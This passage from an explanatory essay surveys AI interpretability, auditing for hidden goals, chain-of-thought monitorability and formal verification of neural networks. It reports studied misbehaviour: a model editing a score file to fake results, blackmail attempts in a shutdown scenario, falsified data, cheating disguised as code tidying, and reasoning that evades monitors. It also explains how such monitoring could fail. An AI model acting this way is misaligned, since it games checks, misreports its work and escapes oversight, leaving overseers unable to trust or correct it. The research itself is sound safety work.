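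Images and ordinary text have no such columns. The brightness of one pixel is almost no help in telling whether a photograph shows a cat, so a curve for each pixel would be useless even if people could read it. The model first has to turn the pixels into facts such as "has whiskers", and the 2016 article in Scientific American reports that computer scientists considered some transparent methods weaker at this step. Language models have to do something similar with text, so Rudin's success with tables does not show that a readable model could replace them.

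She and her co-author also complain that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. This is true of language models too, so the lack of a readable frontier model is weaker evidence than it seems. Steerling-8B is about a fiftieth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and its developers' claim that the loss in performance stays small has not been tested at that scale.

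## How much of a trained network can researchers read today?

Researchers can explain nearly everything that a few very small networks do. In a large language model, they can explain parts of some answers and sometimes find signs of a goal that is not stated in the model's output. In this field, called *mechanistic interpretability*, researchers examine a network's weights and activations to find the methods it uses.

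### A network that adds on a dial

One of the best-understood trained networks adds numbers the way people add hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with the 113 numbers from 0 to 112, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested on the rest. Their main network had one layer and roughly 225,000 weights.

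A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The network had learned to turn each number into an angle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. They add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network doesn't need to subtract anything, because a full turn ends where it began.

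The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and it combines two angles with formulas from school trigonometry, such as

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B - sin A × sin B

For 9 and 5 on the clock, this gives 0 × (-0.866) - (-1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60 degrees. The network then scores each answer by the cosine of the gap between its angle and the total angle. The right answer, 2, has no gap and scores 1, while 3 scores 0.87 and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores -1.

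With 113 numbers on one dial, neighbouring answers would have almost the same score. The network therefore adds up the scores from five dials. As the number goes from 0 to 113, the dials make 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 full turns. An answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998 on the 14-turn dial, nearly as much as the right answer, but -0.99 on the 35-turn dial. If all five dials counted equally, that wrong answer would score about 1.4 in total, and the right answer would score 5.

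A plausible explanation of a network can be false, so Nanda and colleagues checked theirs by altering the network. In 433 of the 512 hidden units, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single dial accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the unit's activation. When the researchers replaced those activations with the formula's values, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five dials from the output made the network perform much worse, while removing everything except the five dials lowered the loss by 70%. This last check is the most convincing, because removing anything important that the explanation had missed should have made the network worse.

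The explanation also let the researchers track learning that the test scores didn't show. The network first memorised its training pairs and failed on new ones for roughly 10,000 passes through the data, then quickly became almost perfect. By measuring how well it could do with the five dials alone, the researchers found that the dial method had been growing since about pass 1,400.

Nanda and colleagues warn that the analysis took a lot of manual work on one simple task, and that larger models use more circuits to do much harder tasks. An explanation of one network also may not fit another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms for the same kind of addition.

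### A network with 432 weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has published much smaller networks that it cannot explain. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection released in 2026, contains models with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC tried hard to understand one with 432 weights but did not succeed.

These particular models find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest one ARC describes takes only two numbers, so it has to say which is smaller. It has 10 weights and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC calculated that rate from the weights, without running the model on examples. The model's answer depends on whether

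a × x - b × y

is positive or negative, where x and y are the two inputs and a and b are positive numbers. The values of a and b depend on which of six regions the inputs fall into. In four regions they guarantee the right answer. In the other two they differ by about one part in 2,048, so the model goes wrong only when x and y are almost equal. Working out how often that happens gives the 1 in 13,000. Measuring the rate as precisely by testing would have taken tens of thousands of examples.

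The 432-weight model has 16 hidden units and picks out the second-largest of ten numbers correctly 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the units do. One tracks the largest number so far, ignoring the most recent, and others do something similar with a different number left out. This makes sense because the second-largest number is the largest one left after the largest overall is removed. ARC used the idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 units in the trained model have dense connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to units in its handmade network.

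The 432-weight model is harder to explain than a network about 500 times as large, partly because the larger network's dial method is unusually tidy and hundreds of its units share it. ARC also sets a higher standard, counting an explanation as adequate only if someone can use it to calculate the model's accuracy from the weights at least as efficiently as by testing random examples. ARC would call meeting that standard for the 432-weight model a major breakthrough. Nanda and colleagues showed which mechanism produced the larger network's right answers, but they measured its accuracy by running it.

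The looser standard is enough for someone who wants to know how a network usually works, but it may not be enough for someone worried about a rare and disastrous failure, which could lie in the part the explanation leaves out. ARC considers understanding AlgZoo's tiny models practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model, because language models can easily do the same tasks.

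### Features and the paths between them

Researchers who study language models usually settle for less than either standard. They often begin with the features in the model's activations, which are hard to pick out because superposition spreads each one over many units. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler network that tries to separate them. It turns the activations from one layer into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from the list. Its training reduces a loss such as

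loss = (rebuilding error)² + penalty × (sum of the numbers in the list)

The penalty keeps most entries in the list at zero. Each entry has its own direction in activation space, and researchers hope each direction will turn out to be one feature.

Suppose an autoencoder has found the three directions from the earlier example, which represent French, chess and recipes in two activations, and reads them in the same way as the network's next layer. It rebuilds the activations for a French text exactly. For a French text about chess, it identifies both features but only at half strength, so it rebuilds (0.25, 0.433) instead of (0.5, 0.866). Autoencoders for real models also fail to rebuild part of the activations, and whatever is in that part has no label.

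The features do not come with names either. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what those texts have in common, or use a language model to do this. They can then test the guess by strengthening the feature. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its language model Claude, and the altered model brought up the bridge in conversations about other things.

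A list of features still does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on tracing that path. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, which produces an *attribution graph* for a single prompt:

1. Researchers train a *replacement model*, in which sparse features do the work of the original's ordinary hidden units.
2. They run both models on the prompt, and add correction terms wherever the replacement differs from the original.
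3. They hold fixed the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier words.
4. With attention fixed, one feature affects the next by simple multiplication, so they can calculate how much each contributed to the answer. They drop the small contributions and draw the rest as a graph.

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". The researchers then replaced the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, highlights another result, that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

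These persuasive examples come from the method's successes. In the companion paper, Anthropic's researchers say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Anthropic's summary of the two papers, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short, simple prompts, and a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. The replacement model is also an imperfect copy. The largest one matched the original model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) on 50% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas's notes on *Circuit Tracing*. The correction terms fix the mismatch on a particular prompt but don't explain it. And because the researchers hold attention fixed, a graph doesn't show why the model drew on one earlier word and ignored another.

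### Words a model is ready to say

A newer method, the *Jacobian lens*, takes much less work to use. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) calculate how a small change to the activations in one layer would alter what the model says, at that point in the text or later. They average the result over a thousand prompts to get one grid of numbers, J, for each layer. Multiplying a layer's activations by J and then applying the model's own output step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the researchers read the highest-scoring words. The method is named after the Jacobian, the mathematical term for such a grid.

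The lens can show words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Before Claude answers "8", the lens shows "spider" among the top words. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". In another test, they replaced "France" with "China", and Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency changed to match. This suggests the lens finds something the model uses, at least in these cases.

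But these patterns account for less than a tenth of the activity inside the model. When the researchers removed the strongest ones throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, though its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared. They also gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Both tasks used its knowledge of Spanish, but only naming the language went through the part that the lens can read.

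The lens has other limits. It can identify only concepts that have their own token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. A list containing "spider" and "legs" does not show how the two are related. Gurnee and colleagues also report that they cannot interpret some lists, and they do not know whether these lists are noise or something they have failed to recognise.

### Looking for a hidden goal

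The early Friendly AI theorists cared about what an AI was trying to achieve, and whether its programmers could find out if it was hiding its goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave an AI a hidden goal and tested whether that goal could be discovered.

Developers often train language models using a *reward model*, another network that scores answers according to what people are likely to prefer. Marks and colleagues taught a language model that reward models have odd biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and to hide this. The language model also exploited other biases that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting, which suggests that it had acquired a general goal of getting high scores from reward models and not just a set of habits.

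Four teams who knew nothing about this goal investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried to provoke the model into revealing the goal. The result therefore does not establish how much reading the network contributed, because being able to search the training data for documents about biased reward models is a large advantage that has little to do with interpretability.

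Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to the same model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared near the top of its lists even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared for a similar model without the hidden goal. This is impressive, but the researchers already knew which two words to look for. In the examples they show, most of the listed words were ordinary, such as "assistant" and "chat", and an auditor without the researchers' knowledge would have had to pick out the two that mattered.

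They also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in one test partly because it recognised the test. In the scenario, the model works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. But words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early on, and in 71% of runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the patterns for these words, that figure fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. It still declined in the great majority, often on ethical grounds. The original replies would have shown only the good behaviour and not its dependence on recognising the test, which should worry anyone who relies on watching how a model behaves.

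One hidden goal is a small sample, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger one. The researchers made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained all 56 not to confess. An AI agent investigated each version with various tools and made ten guesses about what was wrong. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right.

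| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and many texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat, and many messages the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many replies whose opening words the agent's tool had supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, and changes to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

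The three best methods use only the model's text. Tools that look inside the model raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but only when those models had received the weaker training against confession. The tools helped little or not at all with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders were of little use with any group.

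These figures measure how well one agent used the tools, which is not quite the same as what the tools can reveal. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes ignored or failed to interpret good evidence that a tool had produced. The agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one or a patient human expert might do better. But the test was easier in one respect, because the agent knew that every model it examined had something wrong with it.

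Results from realistic audits are more mixed. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that the company's pre-release checks can catch a model trained to sabotage it overtly, which is the easier case. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a model asked to improve a system's performance score edited the score file, and Gurnee and colleagues found "manipulation" in the lens as the model typed the false numbers. The auditors could see the misconduct in the transcript, but the lens added evidence that the model had in some sense represented it as misconduct, which would matter to someone trying to tell cheating from a mistake.

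### Is it worth trying to read everything?

Some researchers have concluded from results like these that the field has been pursuing the wrong goal. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with a *linear probe* for detecting harmful intent in users' messages. A linear probe uses labelled examples to find one direction among the activations that separates harmful messages from harmless ones. The probe is far simpler but performed better, especially on kinds of message not in the examples. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

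Defenders of autoencoders can fairly reply that a probe finds only what someone has already thought to label, while an auditor looking for a hidden goal does not know what to label. The 2025 auditing game gives this argument some support, but autoencoders hardly helped in AuditBench, which tests exactly that situation.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a broader criticism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that complex systems, such as brains and the weather, can rarely be explained through their small parts briefly enough for a person to understand, and that years of trying to explain networks this way have produced little of practical use. They would rather study the patterns that represent whole concepts, without first explaining the units that make them up.

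The modular addition network is only a weak counterexample to the strongest version of this, because arithmetic has a short description and most of what a language model does probably doesn't. The Jacobian lens is arguably a success for the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, since it gives readable results without anyone having explained the underlying circuits.

ARC responds to the problem of length by dropping the requirement that a person can understand the explanation. It hopes to find an algorithm that takes a network's weights and calculates facts about its behaviour, however long the calculation is. ARC calls this ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not "interpretability". If it worked, people could learn how often a network fails without being able to follow why. They would still lack the readable goals that Yudkowsky had in mind in 2001.

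Neel Nanda did much of the work on modular addition and now leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues explain that they have turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to more modest aims. They now choose safety problems where they can measure progress, and try the simplest method first. On this view, a partial reading of a network is useful as one check among several, but researchers shouldn't expect it to settle by itself whether a model is deceptive.

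Nanda judges the Jacobian lens similarly. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), he reports reproducing the central findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He wants to use the lens in audits of Google's models, mainly to suggest hypotheses that auditors can test in other ways. He expects many false positives and does not expect the lens to flag everything important, but adds that "basically no existing interpretability technique meets this bar".

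Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had set a similar standard a year earlier. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he wrote that the company's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The tools have improved since then, and some of the best new results are Anthropic's. But in AuditBench, the most successful method found 58% of the planted behaviours without looking inside the model.

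A detector should also avoid flagging sound models. AuditBench could not measure false alarms because it contained no sound models, and Gurnee and colleagues tested their lens on only a few. To show that Amodei's goal had been met, auditors would need to correctly classify most models in a mixture of sound and unsound ones, without being told which were which.

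## Can a model's written reasoning stand in for readable code?

Researchers do not have to reverse-engineer everything a language model does, because on hard problems the model writes down some of its working before it answers. This chain of thought can run to pages, mostly in ordinary language. Researchers noticed that models gave better answers when told to think out loud, and developers then trained them to do it at length for that reason, not as a safety feature. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that in mid-2023 the company first felt sure it could scale up this training.

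### Why models need to write things down

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation between one token and the next, because its activations pass through the layers once, from first to last. Suppose a network has four layers, each able to do one step of arithmetic, and a problem takes ten steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. The network cannot finish in one pass. But if it writes down its result after four steps, the text serves as working memory and the next pass can start from that number, so three passes are enough.

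*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes an "externalized reasoning property". On hard enough tasks, a transformer has to put some of its reasoning into text, and by default people can understand that text. The second part is less secure, because the architecture forces the model to write something but does not force the words to have their usual meanings. They usually do, because the model first learned language from text that people wrote.

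A chain of thought still differs from source code. A computer carries out the line "if x < 0 then -x else x" as written, for every x. A chain of thought is an output of the same unreadable weights that produce the answer, and it concerns only that answer. An engineer who wants to know how the model will handle a different question has to run the model again.

In some ways, a model's written reasoning is more like a comment in a program than the code itself, because it may be true but doesn't have to be. The four-layer network needs the numbers it writes down to solve a ten-step problem, so in that case they are part of the computation. But it could solve a three-step problem in a single pass and then write any explanation at all.

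### Do models mention what influenced them?

Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. They have no complete account of that reasoning to compare the chain of thought with, so they test faithfulness by changing something and looking at the effect.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a common test. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer. Then they ask again, adding a line at the top that says a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D, an option chosen at random from those the model did not pick. If the model now answers D, the hint probably made the difference, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. If the chain of thought argues only from the facts, it has left out the probable reason for the switch.

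Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports a test of this kind, and Korbak and colleagues cite it as evidence that chains of thought are incomplete. Training a model to reason at length does seem to make its chain of thought more faithful. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), earlier researchers found three reasoning models, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than comparable models without that training. But those researchers used only hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with people, and only one set of exam questions.

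*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. It also warns that searching the text for the hint can mislead, since a model may mention a hint that had no influence. The first point seems fair about explanation, because any short account leaves something out. But it is less reassuring to someone checking for hidden motives, who cares most about the influence the model left out.

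Another kind of test alters the reasoning instead of the question. Researchers have cut Claude's chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them and paraphrased them. If they change "7 × 8 = 56" to "7 × 8 = 54" and the final answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that line. *Lie to Me* reports that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a single faithfulness score for a model can be misleading.

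### Measuring what a monitor can catch

A safety team can accept written reasoning that isn't fully faithful. It mainly needs to know whether a monitor, usually another language model, can detect misbehaviour by reading what the model wrote. Researchers call this property *monitorability*.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how the company measures it. One model performs a task, a second model answers a question about what the first one did, and researchers compare that answer with a separate record of the truth. The monitor might have to detect:

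- whether a change that the researchers made, such as adding a hint, influenced the answer;
- which steps the model took, on problems with few possible routes to a solution;
- whether the result has a certain property, such as being a program that cheats on its tests.

The score, called g-mean², combines two success rates:

score = (share of true cases flagged) × (share of false cases cleared)

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it catches every cheat but clears no honest work. One that catches 80% of the cheats and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In these tests, monitors that read the chain of thought do substantially better than monitors that are given only the model's actions, and longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor.

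A model's chain of thought is most useful to a monitor when the model's actions are ambiguous. A monitor can see that a model has deleted a database without reading its reasoning. But if a model does badly on a safety test, its actions may look the same whether it failed on purpose or could not pass, and the chain of thought may be the only readable evidence of why it failed.

OpenAI has released datasets and code for these tests so that other developers can report comparable results. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a check that needs fewer resources. An ordinary language model rates a chain of thought for *legibility* (how easily a person can follow it) and *coverage* (how much of the necessary reasoning it contains).

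### How training could spoil the record

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by about 40 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argues that reading models' reasoning is a real opportunity to catch misbehavior, but one that may not last. Models that cheat during training have often written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. According to the paper, models may write out such thoughts because they need to in order to complete the task, or merely because they tend to. The need is a better safeguard because training can change a tendency, but nobody knows how much of the success so far depends on each.

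The candour comes partly from how developers train reasoning models. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, they reward only the final answer, so the model gets no reward for making its reasoning look innocent. Korbak and colleagues describe four ways this could change.

The most direct way training can make a model's written reasoning misleading is for developers to grade the reasoning itself. If a grader lowers the reward whenever the text contains a plan to cheat, the model can earn more reward by not cheating, or by cheating without writing the plan down. Grading only the final answer can also affect the reasoning somewhat, because the same weights produce both. A model that learns to sound agreeable in its answers may start to do the same in its reasoning. If developers use a monitor to find and fix flaws in the training tasks, even that might, over many training runs, favour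 models whose cheating the monitor misses.

The other two dangers can arise even if no one grades the reasoning. Training that rewards only correct answers does not reward readable English, so with enough such training a model's reasoning could become text that people cannot follow. Developers could also adopt architectures that let a model reason for longer in its activations before it has to write.

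"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" recommends that developers publish monitorability results and consider them when choosing an architecture or deciding which version of a model to release. But it accepts that developers might be justified in grading the reasoning if doing so made a model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor. It also warns that when a model can do its harmful reasoning in its activations, an innocent chain of thought is not strong evidence that the model is safe.

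### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This was mostly because Astra wrote less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. In several tests, the gap largely closed when researchers compared chains of thought of similar length.

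In one set of health questions, other people's opinions shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning presented what looked like an independent case for those answers. In some programming tasks that had no honest solution, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol more openly described its own as getting around the rules. OpenAI does not take this wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

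OpenAI also tested how well models can control their reasoning text when a user asks them to, for example by avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. This skill is harmless in itself, but it may help a model hide its reasoning. Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one case, a user told Astra not to think about the question, and it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning, then gave the right answer.

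Astra can also do more without written reasoning. The system card cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the tasks it can complete this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long a person would need. The position paper's main reason for hope was that models need to write out their reasoning, and this change weakens that need.

There are reasons to interpret these results cautiously. Much of the evidence about evading monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules, and found no sign that Astra could use unrelated text to hide the reasoning a task required. The desk example is consistent with that last finding, because recalling a fact takes few steps.

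The chain of thought also remained useful to outside evaluators. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in 41.1% of samples at one of its higher reasoning settings, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Partly for that reason, Apollo did not count the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

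### What is causing the decline?

OpenAI has not found the cause. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning by grading it, and quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain the model's greater control over its text. Both that control and the model's ability to work without writing out its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. If OpenAI is right, a developer can avoid two of the dangers described in the position paper and still produce a model that is harder to monitor.

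Under OpenAI's guidelines for training frontier models, published in September 2026 as *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI has disclosed that graders accidentally saw the reasoning during some of the training of earlier models. It argued that this had not damaged monitorability, and an outside reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

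Future changes in architecture could still make written reasoning harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which send activations through the same layers more than once before producing a token. If the four-layer network ran through its layers twice, it could do eight steps in a pass and would need to write down one intermediate result instead of two. The experts Fortune quoted feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Both men had put their names to the 2025 position paper.

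*Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong commentary, predicts that in a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job. The prediction extrapolates a long way from one new model, but OpenAI itself says that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

OpenAI already relies on other evidence. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, its monitoring begins with probes of the model's activations, and other models then review the reasoning and tool use. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* stated that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. The same month, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research work inside the company. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds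 Good Evaluators* reports that one claim Apollo will assess is that the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable.

### The three conditions from 2001

Yudkowsky's "poor man's flight recorder" would work only if the system recorded the AI's wish to hide something before the hiding began, and a person could recognise that wish in the record.

A chain of thought meets the first condition best when a harmful plan takes many steps, because the model then has to write some of them down, but the steps it writes may be the harmless ones. The condition can fail completely for plans that fit within a single pass, and the set of such plans is growing. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore argues that before developers base a safety case on monitoring the chain of thought, they need to establish that their models cannot cause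 a catastrophe without written reasoning.

The second condition holds fairly well while models write plain English, but a reader could still see the relevant sentence and miss its meaning, as Astra's milder descriptions of its workarounds show. The tools are also less trustworthy than Yudkowsky wanted, because the monitor in OpenAI's main tests was GPT-5.6 Sol, a neural network that nobody can fully read.

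Chains of thought do worst on the third condition. Storage is the easy part, and OpenAI's guidelines recommend write-once storage for agents' transcripts, much as Yudkowsky did for his recorder. But he wanted a separate subsystem to write the summaries, whereas a model writes its own chain of thought. A plan to hide something could form in the model's activations before it writes the first word, and tamper-proof storage would then preserve a misleading text.

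## Can anything be proved about a trained network itself?

The early theorists wanted proofs about an AI's changes to its own program. Researchers can now prove something simpler about a trained network, namely which outputs it can give for a stated set of inputs. Such a proof doesn't depend on what the network writes about itself or on knowing what its units are for. Once training ends, the weights are fixed, so the network is a fixed formula that a computer can analyze.

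Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) - ReLU(x - 1)

Suppose someone wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 2. Testing 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 gives outputs of 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. None of these exceeds 1, but the inputs in between remain untested.

*Bound propagation* covers all the inputs at once by passing a range through the network instead of a single number. As x goes from 0 to 2, the first unit's activation also goes from 0 to 2. The second unit's total, x - 1, goes from -1 to 1, so its activation lies between 0 and 1. The output is the first activation minus the second, so it lies between 0 - 1 = -1 and 2 - 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the calculation ignores that both units receive the same x. An output of 2 would require x to be 2 in the first unit and at most 1 in the second.

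Splitting the problem into cases fixes this:

- If x is at most 1, the second unit gives 0 and f(x) = x, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If x is above 1, both units are active and f(x) = x - (x - 1) = 1.

The true range is therefore 0 to 1, which proves the claim. Only the second unit needed splitting, because x is never negative here and the first unit passes it on unchanged. A unit that could be either active or inactive is undecided, and n undecided units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Ten can produce up to 1,024 cases, and 300 up to about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

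Often many of the combinations are impossible. One of the earlier networks for the absolute value was

|x| = 2·ReLU(x) - ReLU(x + 10) + 10

For x between -20 and 20, both units are undecided, but x can't be positive while x + 10 is negative, so only three of the four combinations can occur. The network is correct in two of them. In the third, where x is below -10, the output is always 10, so the proof fails and any input in that region, such as -20, is a counterexample. A verification program finds such an input without anyone understanding why the network contains the number 10, as long as someone runs it on the range from -20 to 20.

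### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made this kind of proof practical for networks with a few hundred units. Earlier tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. It temporarily allows a unit's activation not to match its total, then keeps correcting the mismatches. It splits a unit into active and inactive cases only after correcting that unit five times. It also tightens the bounds on the units' values as it runs. The team often found that after splitting about a tenth of the units, these bounds determined whether each remaining unit was active or inactive.

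Researchers tried to prove properties of prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had first stored the system's advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for aircraft hardware, and then replaced the table with 45 networks that fit in 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden units, takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers had previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't rule out a bad answer between the tested inputs.

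For 42 networks, Katz and colleagues proved, in less than eight hours of total computing time, that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Checking a property about distant, slower aircraft took about four and a half days for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. The program split about 1.5 million cases for this property, a minute fraction of 2^300. In another check, it found an input for which a network's advice disagreed with the original table, and the team planned to correct this by retraining.

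They also proved that verifying ReLU networks is *NP-complete*, which puts it among a large group of problems for which nobody has found a method that is fast in every case. The proof builds logic out of units. Let a, b and c each be 0 or 1, and let

y = 1 - ReLU(1 - (a + b + c))

Then y is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if they are all 0, so this unit checks the condition "a or b or c". To check a condition containing "not a", the network uses 1 - a. If a network adds up the results for n such conditions, its output is n only when every condition holds. Deciding whether the output can be n therefore means deciding whether some choice of 0s and 1s satisfies all the conditions. This problem is called 3-SAT, and most computer scientists believe no method can solve every large example quickly. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would also solve 3-SAT quickly. But this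 result is about the worst case, and the aircraft networks turned out to be much easier to verify.

### What verification programs can do now

Researchers have compared their programs in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that the networks and the specifications grew larger and more complex every year. In the latest results, three programs answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

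The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with case splitting, as in the two-unit example, but it computes much tighter bounds and runs on graphics processors. In the main part of the competition, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions (94%), with 1,982 claimed proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

| Network | Number of weights | What must hold | Questions α,β-CROWN settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | about 13,000 | The advice is acceptable throughout a region | 186 of 186 |
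| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | The class stays the same when the sentence is reworded | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG16, which classifies photographs | 138 million | The label survives small changes to the pixels | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives small changes to the pixels | 123 of 200 |

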